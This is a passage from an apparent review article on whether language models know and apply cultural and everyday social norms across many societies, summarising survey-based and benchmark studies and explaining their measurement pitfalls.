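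## Do models know how norms differ between societies?

The 555 American scenarios do not test whether a model knows anything about other countries, because a model that treated every country as the United States would have scored just as well. Researchers need answers to the same questions from people in many countries, and the first surveys they used were about moral controversies.

### GPT-3 and the World Values Survey

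Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested several early models, of which GPT-3 was the largest. In their main method, they wrote two opposite sentences for each topic and country, such as "In Italy getting a divorce is right" and the same sentence ending in "wrong", and measured the probability the model assigned to the last word of each. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If "right" had a probability of 2% and "wrong" 1%, the score would be log 2, or about 0.7. Equal probabilities give 0, and a negative score means that the condemning word was more probable. They averaged the scores from five such pairs so that the result would not depend on one choice of words.

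In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated 19 topics, including divorce, bribery and political violence. Across 1,028 combinations of topic and country, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey averages. The correlation was 0.85 on a separate list of 100 judgements that English speakers had rated online, where the sentences didn't name a country.

The two lists differed in difficulty, so the contrast may overstate how much better GPT-3 knows the norms of English speakers than those of other people. Ramezani and Xu point out that the English speakers' list has many items on which most of the world agrees, such as not killing people, while the survey covers divorce and abortion. The results also depended on the method. When GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead, its correlation fell to 0.35 on the World Values Survey but rose from 0.50 to 0.66 on the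 eight topics of the Pew survey.

GPT-3 was more accurate about norms in rich Western countries than elsewhere. It portrayed homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable in rich Western countries than people there say they are. In other countries, it overstated how acceptable abortion, euthanasia and casual sex are. Both errors understate the differences between the two groups of countries. GPT-3 also overstated how acceptable wife-beating and political violence are outside the rich West, which looks more like a stereotype.

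Ramezani and Xu gave a smaller model, GPT-2, further training on the survey answers. Its correlation with those answers rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of topic and country left out of the training. Its correlation with the English speakers' list fell from 0.80 to 0.71, so training on many countries made it worse at the norms it had previously predicted best.

GPT-2 improved almost as much (from 0.23 to 0.76) on countries that the researchers had kept out of the training entirely. It can't have learned much about those countries from a survey that didn't mention them, so it presumably improved by learning how people in general rate each topic.

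### What a pooled correlation can hide

Ramezani and Xu pooled their data, putting every combination of topic and country into one calculation. People condemn stealing nearly everywhere and accept divorce in many places, so a model that knows only how people generally judge each topic can do well on a pooled measure. The invented scores below run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

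| Topic | Country | Survey average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Divorce | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Divorce | C | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stealing | A | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Stealing | B | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stealing | C | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The model ranks the countries in exactly the wrong order on both topics, so its correlation within each topic is −1. But the correlation over all six rows is 0.96, because the gap between divorce and stealing is much larger than the gaps between countries.

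Pooling can also lower a model's score. A model that ranked the countries perfectly on every topic, but rated stealing as more acceptable than divorce, would get a poor pooled score. GPT-3's pooled score of 0.41 could therefore reflect errors about topics, countries or both.

This makes later progress hard to interpret. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) had 20 models recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about them briefly and then give a score. On the same 19 topics and 55 countries, Claude 3 Opus reached a pooled correlation of 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.89. Models have clearly improved, but it is unclear at what. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, but this gap is also ambiguous. Where people condemn nearly all 19 topics, the topics' average ratings lie close together, so the correlation can be low even if the errors are no larger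 than elsewhere.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer as respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries, and calculated both kinds of correlation from the same answers. For the better model, the correlation pooled over 42 questions was 0.82, while the median of the correlations calculated across countries for each question separately was 0.44.

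The 2026 results on everyday norms, described below, use this second method, scenario by scenario. GPT-5 scored 0.27. That score can't be compared with GPT-3's 0.41 or Claude 3 Opus's 0.90, so it doesn't show that models have got worse. The same model could score 0.9 by one method and 0.2 by the other.

### How people in 90 societies judged the same scenarios

The GSEN, introduced in the first section, has the data this method needs because people in all 90 societies judged the same 150 scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues collected the ratings between July 2023 and May 2024, and a society's average for one scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings. They recoded the six-point scale to run from −2.5 to +2.5, and the figures from here on use the recoded scale.

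In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, lead researcher Kimmo Eriksson says his team mostly found similarities between cultures, though one might expect enormous differences. For example, people all over the world object to headphones at a funeral but accept them in the street.

People in different societies also largely agree on what is wrong with a behaviour. The survey asked some participants whether a critic of each scenario would mainly object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Laughing out loud in a library, for instance, struck people as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as senseless. Answers about vulgarity from the more individualistic half of the societies had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the less individualistic half.

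Societies differ more in how much weight they give each objection. The researchers scored each society on what they call individualistic morality, which puts care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. For example, they asked whether it is right to hurt someone or to be disloyal to one's kin if one must do one or the other. Sweden scored highest and Ethiopia lowest. Higher-scoring societies were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The differences are small but fairly systematic, so a well-informed model could in principle predict many of them.

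### Size and pattern

A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies, their pattern, or both. Compression measures the size as the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A value below 1 means that the model understates the differences. To measure the pattern, cross-cultural accuracy uses the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, calculated for each scenario and then averaged over scenarios.

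Suppose three societies rate a scenario −1, 0 and 1.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Both models shrink the differences between societies to 40% of their true size. Model 1 gets the pattern right, so anyone who knew about the compression could correct its estimates by multiplying them by 2.5. Doing the same to Model 2's estimates would make them worse, because it rates the strictest society as the most permissive. Model 2's mean absolute error is 0.93, while a model that showed no differences and gave 0 for all three societies would have an error of 0.67.

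### Four models compared with the survey

In their 2026 comparison, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give each scenario. They asked five times for each of the roughly 13,500 combinations of society and scenario and averaged the answers. They later did the same with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two right-hand columns below compare scenarios within each society, as the American study did.

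| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Within-society correlation | Within-society mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

All four models were good at judging which scenarios a society finds more acceptable, but poor at judging which societies find a given scenario more acceptable. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. Depending on the model, the cross-cultural correlation was below 0.3 for 49% to 66% of scenarios.

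In a scenario with GPT-5's average figures, if one society's rating is one point higher than another's, GPT-5's estimate will on average be only about 0.13 points higher (the product of the two measures, 0.49 × 0.27). Hardly any user would notice that difference on a scale five points wide.

Each average in the survey comes from about 54 ratings, so some of the measured differences between societies are due to chance. The researchers estimate that even perfect knowledge of the true averages would give a correlation of only about 0.90. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the cross-cultural correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40, which is still low.

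The models understated the differences between countries, but not simply because they avoided extreme answers. Within a society, they spread their ratings of good and bad behaviour 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey averages.

The models also lost much of their lead over individual people. In the American study by Strimling and colleagues, every model came closer to the average than at least 96% of participants did. Across the 90 societies, that share ranged from 46% for GPT-5.4 to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also varied widely between societies, with GPT-5 outperforming 94% of respondents in one and 5% in another. These comparisons are again between the models' predictions and people's own opinions.

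### What the researchers predicted in advance

Eriksson and colleagues noticed two patterns in the GPT-5 survey results: the compression, and better accuracy for behaviours that people call vulgar. They had registered that survey in September 2025 without any hypotheses, and anyone who looks through enough data will find some pattern by luck. To guard against this, they preregistered both patterns as predictions in April 2026, which means they filed the predictions and the rules for judging them before collecting data from the other three models. Both predictions held in all three.

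The researchers did not register a prediction of the weak cross-cultural correlation, but it appeared in every model. They also disclose that a software fault dropped most of GPT-5's answers from their first analysis. Fixing it changed GPT-5's compression from 0.58 to 0.49 and its correlation from 0.21 to 0.27. The fault didn't affect the registered tests, which used only the other three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering, a small departure from the registration, which said that no model would.

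### Compression on other subjects

Models also understate differences between countries on subjects other than etiquette. All four models in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) substantially underestimated how much life satisfaction varies between countries, even though the researchers had specified where each respondent lived. In Wang's study of European attitudes, the better model produced a spread between countries that was 22% of the true size when given only a respondent's country, age and gender, and 28% when given a full profile.

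Wang also estimated each country's answers without a language model, by averaging those of its neighbours. These averages ranked the countries somewhat better than the model did (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.44) and had less than a third of its error. The GSEN comparison has no such baseline. If neighbour averages did better there too, the results for Bolivia and Chile would be a better guide to Peru's norms than GPT-5's answers. However, Wang's models were much smaller than those in the GSEN comparison, and larger models may do better. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), for instance, the country averages of samples simulated by Claude had correlations of up to 0.65 with the real averages across the 27 members of the European Union.

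Wang found that the way an answer scale is numbered can make a model look more ignorant than it is. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and on ten of these the numbers ran against the direction of the question, so that, for example, a high number meant disagreement. Describing both ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. The GSEN prompts already did so, so numbering probably doesn't explain the weak results there. Eriksson and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 100, and a plainer question that asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was. On the 30 scenarios used in these tests, compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 and the correlations between 0.22 and 0.33.

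### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The averages conceal large differences between behaviours. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was highest for kissing on the mouth (0.62), flirting (0.58) and cursing (0.42). It was lowest for using a mobile phone (0.12), reading the newspaper (0.11) and talking (0.07), for which GPT-5's answers barely predicted which societies were stricter. The order was much the same for the other models.

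Models tend to predict norms more accurately for behaviours that people call vulgar. This link held after the researchers controlled for how much societies differ over each scenario, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. Models were not more accurate for behaviours that people called inconsiderate or senseless. The link is provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours, although for GPT-5 it held when any one of them was removed.

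Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. This fits the idea that people write norms down mainly when outsiders need to know them. Travel writers warn tourists about kissing in public, but hardly anyone would explain how Slovenians feel about reading a newspaper on the bus.

A model could also rank countries fairly well on kissing norms by knowing how religious and traditional each country is, without knowing anything about kissing there. The human survey found that tolerance of vulgar behaviour rises with individualistic morality, and that this morality goes with weaker religious belief. Differences over newspapers may not follow so simple a rule. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether models predict kissing norms better than a country's religiosity alone does.

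### More and less developed societies

Earlier studies led researchers to expect lower accuracy for poorer countries, and at first the GSEN comparison seems to support this. The correlation between estimates and ratings within a society averaged 0.86 to 0.91 in the West (including all of Europe), depending on the model, and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. Eriksson and colleagues then removed each society's overall leniency or strictness and compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. The error was smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77.

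But a model can produce this pattern even if it has learned no more about rich countries than about others. For example, it might estimate +2 for every acceptable behaviour and −2 for every unacceptable one, whatever the country. Its estimates would then be off by 0.5 in a society whose real averages are +1.5 and −1.5, and by 1.2 in one whose averages are +0.8 and −0.8.

The real models do exaggerate such contrasts. More developed societies also tended to have more widely spread ratings and to be closer to the world average. Once the researchers allowed for both, the link with development became weak for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and statistically undetectable for the other two. This doesn't rule out a real Western advantage, because development and spread are too closely related for the analysis to fully separate them.

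The narrow spread in some societies might come from the survey itself. Participants who click at random pull every average towards the middle, and Eriksson and colleagues report that the share who passed an attention check varied dramatically between societies. If careless answers were more common in less developed societies, some of the error attributed to models there would come from the survey.

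Another of their measures shows no Western advantage. The researchers calculated how much of each society's difference from the world average each model recovered, where 1 would be full recovery. GPT-5 averaged 0.25 in the West, 0.25 in Africa and 0.38 in Asia, and the other three models also did best in Asia. So the models' general picture of acceptable behaviour fits Western societies best, but they seem no better at capturing what makes Western societies distinctive than what makes other societies distinctive.

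### Prompts in local languages

The survey's participants had answered in their own languages, while the models had read English prompts. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The cross-cultural correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the errors fell slightly. Compression improved more, with the largest change in Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.41 to 0.82. Claude's correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, however, so the differences it predicted between societies became much larger but only slightly more accurate.

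One reason could be that the prompt's language shifts the answers. If a Turkish prompt produces more lenient ratings for every country, asking about each country in its own language will make the estimates differ more between countries, even if the model has learned nothing about them. To check, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, using all four countries' languages for each. Using each country's own language brought the estimates from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly closer to the surveyed differences, but the improvement was no bigger than its standard error. It did not help the other two models.

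Comparing Algeria and Saudi Arabia is an especially clean test because people in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the difference the survey found between them, in English or in Arabic.

### Prompts that name students, or no society

On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. The samples were not meant to represent whole nations. The models might therefore have described Japanese people accurately, for example, but scored lower because most of the Japanese participants were students.

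Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 54 societies with enough students. The averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely changed its accuracy (0.30 against 0.28). The second result is more informative, because students made up most of the full samples and the two sets of averages were bound to be similar. The first comparison is therefore weak evidence about older people or villagers whom the survey never reached. The researchers also point to three sets of values in the same survey, including belief in God, on which the society averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. This makes it less likely that the samples distorted the ranking of the societies, though a sample could match national views on God without matching views on everyday norms such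 as headphone use.

The researchers also asked each model to rate the scenarios with no society named. Three of the four models gave default answers closest to their own answers for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's default answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' defaults did not match the answers of real Americans especially well. When the researchers ranked the 90 surveyed societies by how closely they matched each model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

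### Estimating change over twenty years

The psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues had asked about 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the same societies between 2000 and 2003. Most norms have barely changed since then, but Eriksson and colleagues found that the small changes were consistent across societies. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in their main analysis, and listening to headphones became more acceptable in nearly all of them, while flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most.

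In the 2026 comparison, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models for each society's ratings now and twenty years earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of the scenarios that changed, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. Always guessing that a scenario had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%. Some of the models' success came from the ten scenarios about headphones, which have become so common that the change is easy to guess. Without those scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change fell from 0.46 to 0.35 for Gemini and was close to zero or slightly negative for the others.

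### Newer models

All four models now have successors. The researchers used some of these, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to help check and edit the paper, but did not test them. No GSEN results for the successors seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The closest recent evidence is *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6. It used 2,348 norms from 49 countries, collected partly from researchers who live there. Each model was given a norm and had to pick its country from four options, or answer that the norm was universal or that none of the options fitted. GPT-5.4 picked a wrong country for 23% of the norms and Claude Opus 4.7 for 19%. The test measures whether models recognize customs, many of them well documented. It doesn't measure how well they judge how much more one society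 minds a behaviour than another, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7 compresses those differences less than Opus 4.6.

The wrong answers suggest that models know regions better than countries. Each question offered three wrong countries, one from the same region as the right country and two from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same-region country for 11% of norms and the other two for a combined 8%, so it chose the same-region country more than twice as often as either of the others. The pattern for GPT-5.4 was similar. Liang and colleagues also showed both models statements that attributed a norm to the wrong country in the right region. About half the time, each model accepted the statement or gave further wrong guidance, as judged by GPT-5.5.

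Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct, because the test assigns each norm to a single country and neighbouring countries often share customs. For example, it labels the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as Chinese. People in both China and Japan avoid this because it recalls a funeral rite, but a model that answered "Japan" would be marked wrong.

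## Can models apply a norm to a particular situation?

People usually ask a chatbot for help with a task, such as planning a dinner or writing a card, and rarely ask directly about a norm that may apply to it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green hat, which in China implies that a man's wife has been unfaithful. Suppose a user wants a cheerful card to go with a green hat for a Chinese colleague. The model first has to recognize that the hat could be a problem, although the user asked only about the card. It then has to retrieve the Chinese norm and judge whether the gift follows it, breaks it or falls outside it, as a green hat for a Saudi colleague would.

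A model can do well on tests of recognition and still fail to apply a norm to a particular situation. The question "Can one give a green hat to a Chinese man?" already points to the hat, so the model doesn't have to notice that the hat might matter. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which a request for sunscreen advice may also raise expectations about suitable clothing. A model added advice on clothing when the prompt included guidance on the relevant norms.

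### One story with three kinds of context

The founding test of this ability is NormAd, the collection that includes the story of Sarah eating with her left hand. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (*NORMAD*, 2024) built it from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, whose editors interview members of each community and have experts check the result. They had GPT-4 turn the guide's norms into short stories that give no hint of where they take place. They used GPT-4 again to remove faulty stories, and had people check a sample. This left 2,633 stories from 75 countries about eating, visiting, gifts and basic etiquette. In each story a character follows a norm (the correct answer is "yes"), breaks it ("no"), or does something the norm doesn't cover ("neither").

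In one story, Michael has dinner at a friend's house and eagerly finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. As with Sarah's story, the model must say whether this was acceptable, given one of three kinds of context:

- **The country only:** Egypt.
- **The country and a value:** Egypt, and respect and appreciation for the host's effort in preparing and presenting the meal.
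- **The rule:** it is correct to leave a small amount of food on the plate, to signify abundance and show appreciation.

The correct answer is "no". When the prompt includes the rule, the task is close to reading comprehension. Stating the value may help less than one would expect, because in many places guests show appreciation by finishing their food. The value could therefore make a model that doesn't know the Egyptian custom more confident in the wrong answer.

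Even in the country-only version, the question is directly about what Michael did. NormAd therefore tests retrieval and judgement, but hardly tests whether a model would detect the problem without being asked about it.

### The first results

When the prompt included the rule, the best model apart from GPT-4 was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which got 81.8% of the stories right. The best models scored 59% to 63% when the prompt gave the country and the value, and 51% to 56% when it gave only the country. Random guessing would score about 33%.

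GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule, but Rao and colleagues warn that it may have had an unfair advantage because it had generated the stories. If GPT-4 misread a norm when writing a story, it would probably misread it the same way on the test and be marked correct. It had also helped decide which stories to keep. The best score given in the paper's abstract, below 82%, excludes GPT-4.

People did much better, though the samples were small. Two graduate students from India judged 480 stories with the rule provided and got 95.6% right. For the version with a country and a value, three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories from their own country. Their majority verdicts were 91.6% correct, or about 33 out of 36. But each student judged only one familiar country, while the models were tested on 75. Nobody measured how well people do when they see only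 the country.

The early models were worst at gift-giving, even when the prompt stated the rule. Norms about gifts are often very specific about number, colour and presentation. The models also did badly on stories where the correct answer was "neither". Five of the best models averaged 42% on these stories with the rule in the prompt, while the two students scored 98%.

Accuracy also varied by region. When told the country and the value, the stronger models were more accurate on stories from English-speaking countries such as the United States than on those from African-Islamic countries such as Saudi Arabia. The weaker models did poorly on stories from all regions. Rao and colleagues suspect that larger models and better training mostly improved the use of Western cultural cues.

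### Newer models and the meaning of "neither"

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a corrected version of NormAd with 2,615 stories. The two strongest were GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | Rule | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2024) | 95.6% | 91.6% | not tested |
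| Best models of 2024 | 82% (GPT-4: 88%) | 59–63% | 51–56% |
| GPT-5.6 | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |

A Mistral 7B model scored 82% with the rule in the first study and 75% in the second, so small differences between the two studies mean little. The breakdown by correct answer gives a very different picture from the overall scores, which suggest that models have barely improved at judging a story from the country alone.

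| Correct answer | GPT-5.6, rule | GPT-5.6, country only | Gemini 3.8 Flash, rule | Gemini 3.8 Flash, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 98% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| No | 96% | 62% | 97% | 91% |
| Neither | 72% | 1% | 84% | 0% |

When given only the country, both models got almost every "neither" story wrong. Singh and colleagues argue that this is largely due to a flaw in the test. In one of the original stories, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives, and Alex offers the newcomer some of the meal. The story's rule is that it's okay to compliment the food whether or not one likes it. This has nothing to do with sharing lunch, so the correct answer is "neither". But a model given only the word "Mexico", without the rule, can only judge whether sharing lunch is acceptable there, and a reasonable "yes" is marked wrong.

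Stories whose correct answer is neither "yes" nor "no" make up 30% of the collection. A model with perfect knowledge of the etiquette of all 75 countries would therefore score 69.5% if it always answered "yes" or "no". Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3%, which is close to that limit. Given only the country, it answered 94% of the yes-or-no stories correctly, and GPT-5.6 answered 80% correctly.

The wording of the question adds to the problem, because the prompt doesn't explain whether "neither" means the norm doesn't apply or the case is ambiguous. When Singh and colleagues added a definition, average accuracy on the "neither" stories rose from 47% to 80% with the rule, and from 14% to 50% with the country and value. But the models began to answer "neither" too often, and their accuracy on the other stories fell by about 13 percentage points.

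*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports much lower accuracy for GPT-5. On the "yes" and "no" stories, the only ones it used, GPT-5 got 59% right without the country in the prompt and 54% with it, hardly better than guessing. But in the test by Singh and colleagues, Mistral 7B, a far weaker model, got 79% of such stories right from the country alone. GPT-5's low score therefore probably has more to do with the prompt or the scoring than with its knowledge of etiquette.

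Gift-giving was still the hardest subject in 2026, at all three levels of context. In 22 stories, somebody breaks a Latin American norm about gifts. When the only context was the country, one of the seven models wrongly accepted the behaviour in all 22 stories, while another accepted it in just one. The regional gap is less clear than before. Singh and colleagues report only a marginal difference, between Confucian and Latin American countries. However, five of their seven models were small, so their averages are weak evidence about whether the strongest models still favour English-speaking countries.

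### A test without the easy questions

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 tasks, one of which used NormAd. In that task, the models saw 150 stories with only the country named and scored about 48% on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

That score covers only stories that at least one of three baseline models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B) got wrong. Li and colleagues removed the rest to keep the test difficult, so the score isn't a general accuracy rate. Suppose all three baseline models had solved the same half of the original stories, and a new model gets 95% of that half and 48% of the other half right. Its accuracy on the full set would be about 72%, but its test score would be 48%.

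The filter also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the 18 models tested and one of the three used to choose the stories. The filter therefore removed some stories that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly, which puts it at a disadvantage against an equally good model not used in the filtering.

The remaining stories may also include too many whose correct answer is "neither". If the baseline models missed nearly all of these stories, as the models tested by Singh and colleagues did, then the filter kept nearly all of them. Before filtering, Li and colleagues removed stories they considered ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which may have included some of these. Still, part of the low average could come from questions that nobody can answer from a country's name.

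### Taboos hidden in requests

He and colleagues tested the step that NormAd leaves out. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and used three kinds of question about them. Direct questions ask whether something is allowed, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man. Control questions change a detail so that the taboo no longer applies, for example by making the recipient Saudi. Trap questions are ordinary-looking requests that lead towards breaking the taboo without mentioning it. GPT-4o wrote the trap questions and also judged the replies, and its judgments agreed well with human annotators'.

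| Model (English questions) | Direct questions answered correctly | Needless objections to control questions | Offensive replies to trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 20% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 76% | 13% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 87% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the fewest needless objections of the 12 models tested, but it was also among the most likely to fall into the traps. These results may depend as much on how often the model objects in general as on its knowledge of norms. A model that seldom objects to anything will do well on the control questions and badly on the traps.

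He and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B broke taboos that they could recognize. The models did so for 49% to 76% of all taboos, depending on the language. These figures may be too high. The researchers credit GPT-4o-mini with recognizing 95% of the taboos, although it answered only 76% of the direct English questions correctly. Each taboo had several questions, so one correct answer may have been enough to count as recognition, and one bad reply enough to count as a violation. However the taboos are counted, both models answered most direct questions correctly and gave offensive replies to most traps.

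The traps were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often a chatbot offends people in everyday use. He et al. also tested only small models and one larger model from 2025.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that leading models reliably worked out a user's cultural background from a conversation, but didn't adapt their answers to it unless the prompt guided them to reason about it. Sarvam-M's suggestion of pizza to Indian essay writers, described in the first section, fits this pattern.

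### Norms for people and norms for chatbots

Some norms also apply to the conversation with the chatbot itself. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people from norms for how an AI system should converse. Tipping a waiter is a norm between people, so a chatbot can't break it but can mislead a user into breaking it. The Canadian norm against raising a person's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies to both people and chatbots, since a chatbot could break it by asking a nosy question. People may also hold a chatbot to a different standard, for instance by expecting more deference from it than from another person.

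The researchers looked for norm violations in open-ended replies. They took norms from NormAd and generated 40 prompts for each norm, one for every combination of four kinds of request and five ways of involving the norm, with and without the country's name. Some prompts challenged the norm or encouraged the model to break it, while others were unrelated to it. After the model replied, a second model picked out the norms that seemed relevant, and another model-based check looked for violations.

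| Model | Between people, country not named | Between people, country named | For AI, country not named | For AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Only Gemini committed clearly fewer violations when the country was named, and only for norms between people. Missing information about the country is therefore probably not the main cause of violations, since naming it should then have helped all three models.

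The rates are uncertain because the judging models had to notice which norms were relevant and decide whether a reply broke them, which are the abilities being tested. Cheng and colleagues did not check the judgements with human experts, and they present the results as a demonstration of the method.

They found fewer violations for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China and South Korea. He and colleagues found almost the opposite. Several of their models gave more offensive replies when the culture was closer to the one associated with the prompt's language. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the correlation between cultural distance and offensive replies was −0.47. The two studies used different norms and different kinds of prompt, so it is unclear for which countries models are most likely to cause offence.

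### Advice for Danish radio listeners

Real problems often involve several norms at once and have no single correct answer. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel of usually three guests advises listeners. In one, a listener is troubled because her partner goes for walks with his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. Each model received only the dilemma and a request for advice, as if from an ordinary user.

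The researchers used other models to extract the suggestions from each reply and match them with the panel's. The overall score is the average of two scores, stated agreement and explicit agreement. Stated agreement is the number of matching suggestions on which the panel and the model take the same side, divided by the total number of suggestions from both. Explicit agreement is the share of matching suggestions on which they take the same side.

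Suppose the panel makes four suggestions about Finn and a model makes six. Three of them match. The panel and the model both recommend two of these, but the panel advises against the third, confronting Pia. Stated agreement is 2/10 (0.20), explicit agreement is 2/3 (0.67), and the overall score is 0.43. If the model adds four sensible suggestions that the panel didn't mention, stated agreement falls to 2/14 and the overall score to 0.40.

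The measure therefore penalizes long answers. Even a perfect match would score only 0.75 overall, because stated agreement would be 4/8 if the panel and the model made the same four suggestions.

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin-large | 0.484 |

Mistral Small is much smaller than GPT-5, but its lead is statistically solid. Kostiuk and colleagues link this lead to shorter and more general advice, while larger models often gave long, detailed lists. This makes it doubtful that Mistral Small knows more about Danish norms. Odin-large came last, although a Danish company provides it. Similarly, the models built for India did no better on Indian norms than general-purpose models.

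The panel is an imperfect standard too, because the guests are public figures who may avoid controversial opinions on air. The producers also have reason to choose entertaining dilemmas. The researchers checked individual steps of their method against human judgement, but not the final scores. Since all the dilemmas are Danish, the results can't show whether the models were applying Danish norms or giving advice that would suit a worried partner almost anywhere.

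### Where the failures arise

Faulty judgement seems to be the smallest problem for the strongest models. When the prompt stated a rule that applied to the story, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each identified at least 96% of the acceptable behaviour and at least 96% of the unacceptable behaviour. They made more mistakes when the rule didn't apply, but some of those mistakes came from the unexplained word "neither".

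Smaller models have more trouble judging whether a rule is relevant. Singh and colleagues asked about this separately from whether the behaviour was acceptable. A rule about leaving food on the plate is equally relevant to a guest who leaves some and a guest who doesn't. Yet the five small models, when given the rule, were 6 to 60 percentage points more likely to call it irrelevant if the character had broken it. For the two stronger models, the difference was under one percentage point.

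Missing knowledge still matters, but more for some models than others. GPT-5.6's success rate at identifying unacceptable behaviour fell from 96% when the prompt stated the rule to 62% when it gave only the country, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 97% to 91%. Some of GPT-5.6's errors could also come from leniency. Michael clearly means well when he empties his plate, so a model might judge his behaviour acceptable even if it can state the Egyptian custom.

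The results on hidden taboos suggest that the more serious weakness is failing to notice that a norm is relevant, or failing to act on it, at least in the models from 2025 and earlier that He and colleagues tested. NormAd can't show whether GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same weakness. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model on the same norms in three ways: with a direct question, with the rule stated, and with the norm hidden in an ordinary request.

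A model may also retrieve the right norm but not apply it. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested three open models with prompts that named a country but stated a norm contradicting the country's real one. Among the cases that the models had answered correctly when given only the country, they resisted the false norm in only 26%, 24% and 52%. The paper concludes that the models still had the knowledge but gave too much weight to the prompt. Following the prompt can be right, however. If a user in Cairo says that her family likes guests to finish everything, a good adviser would tell Michael to empty his plate.

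## Do models' choices in moral dilemmas vary as human choices do?
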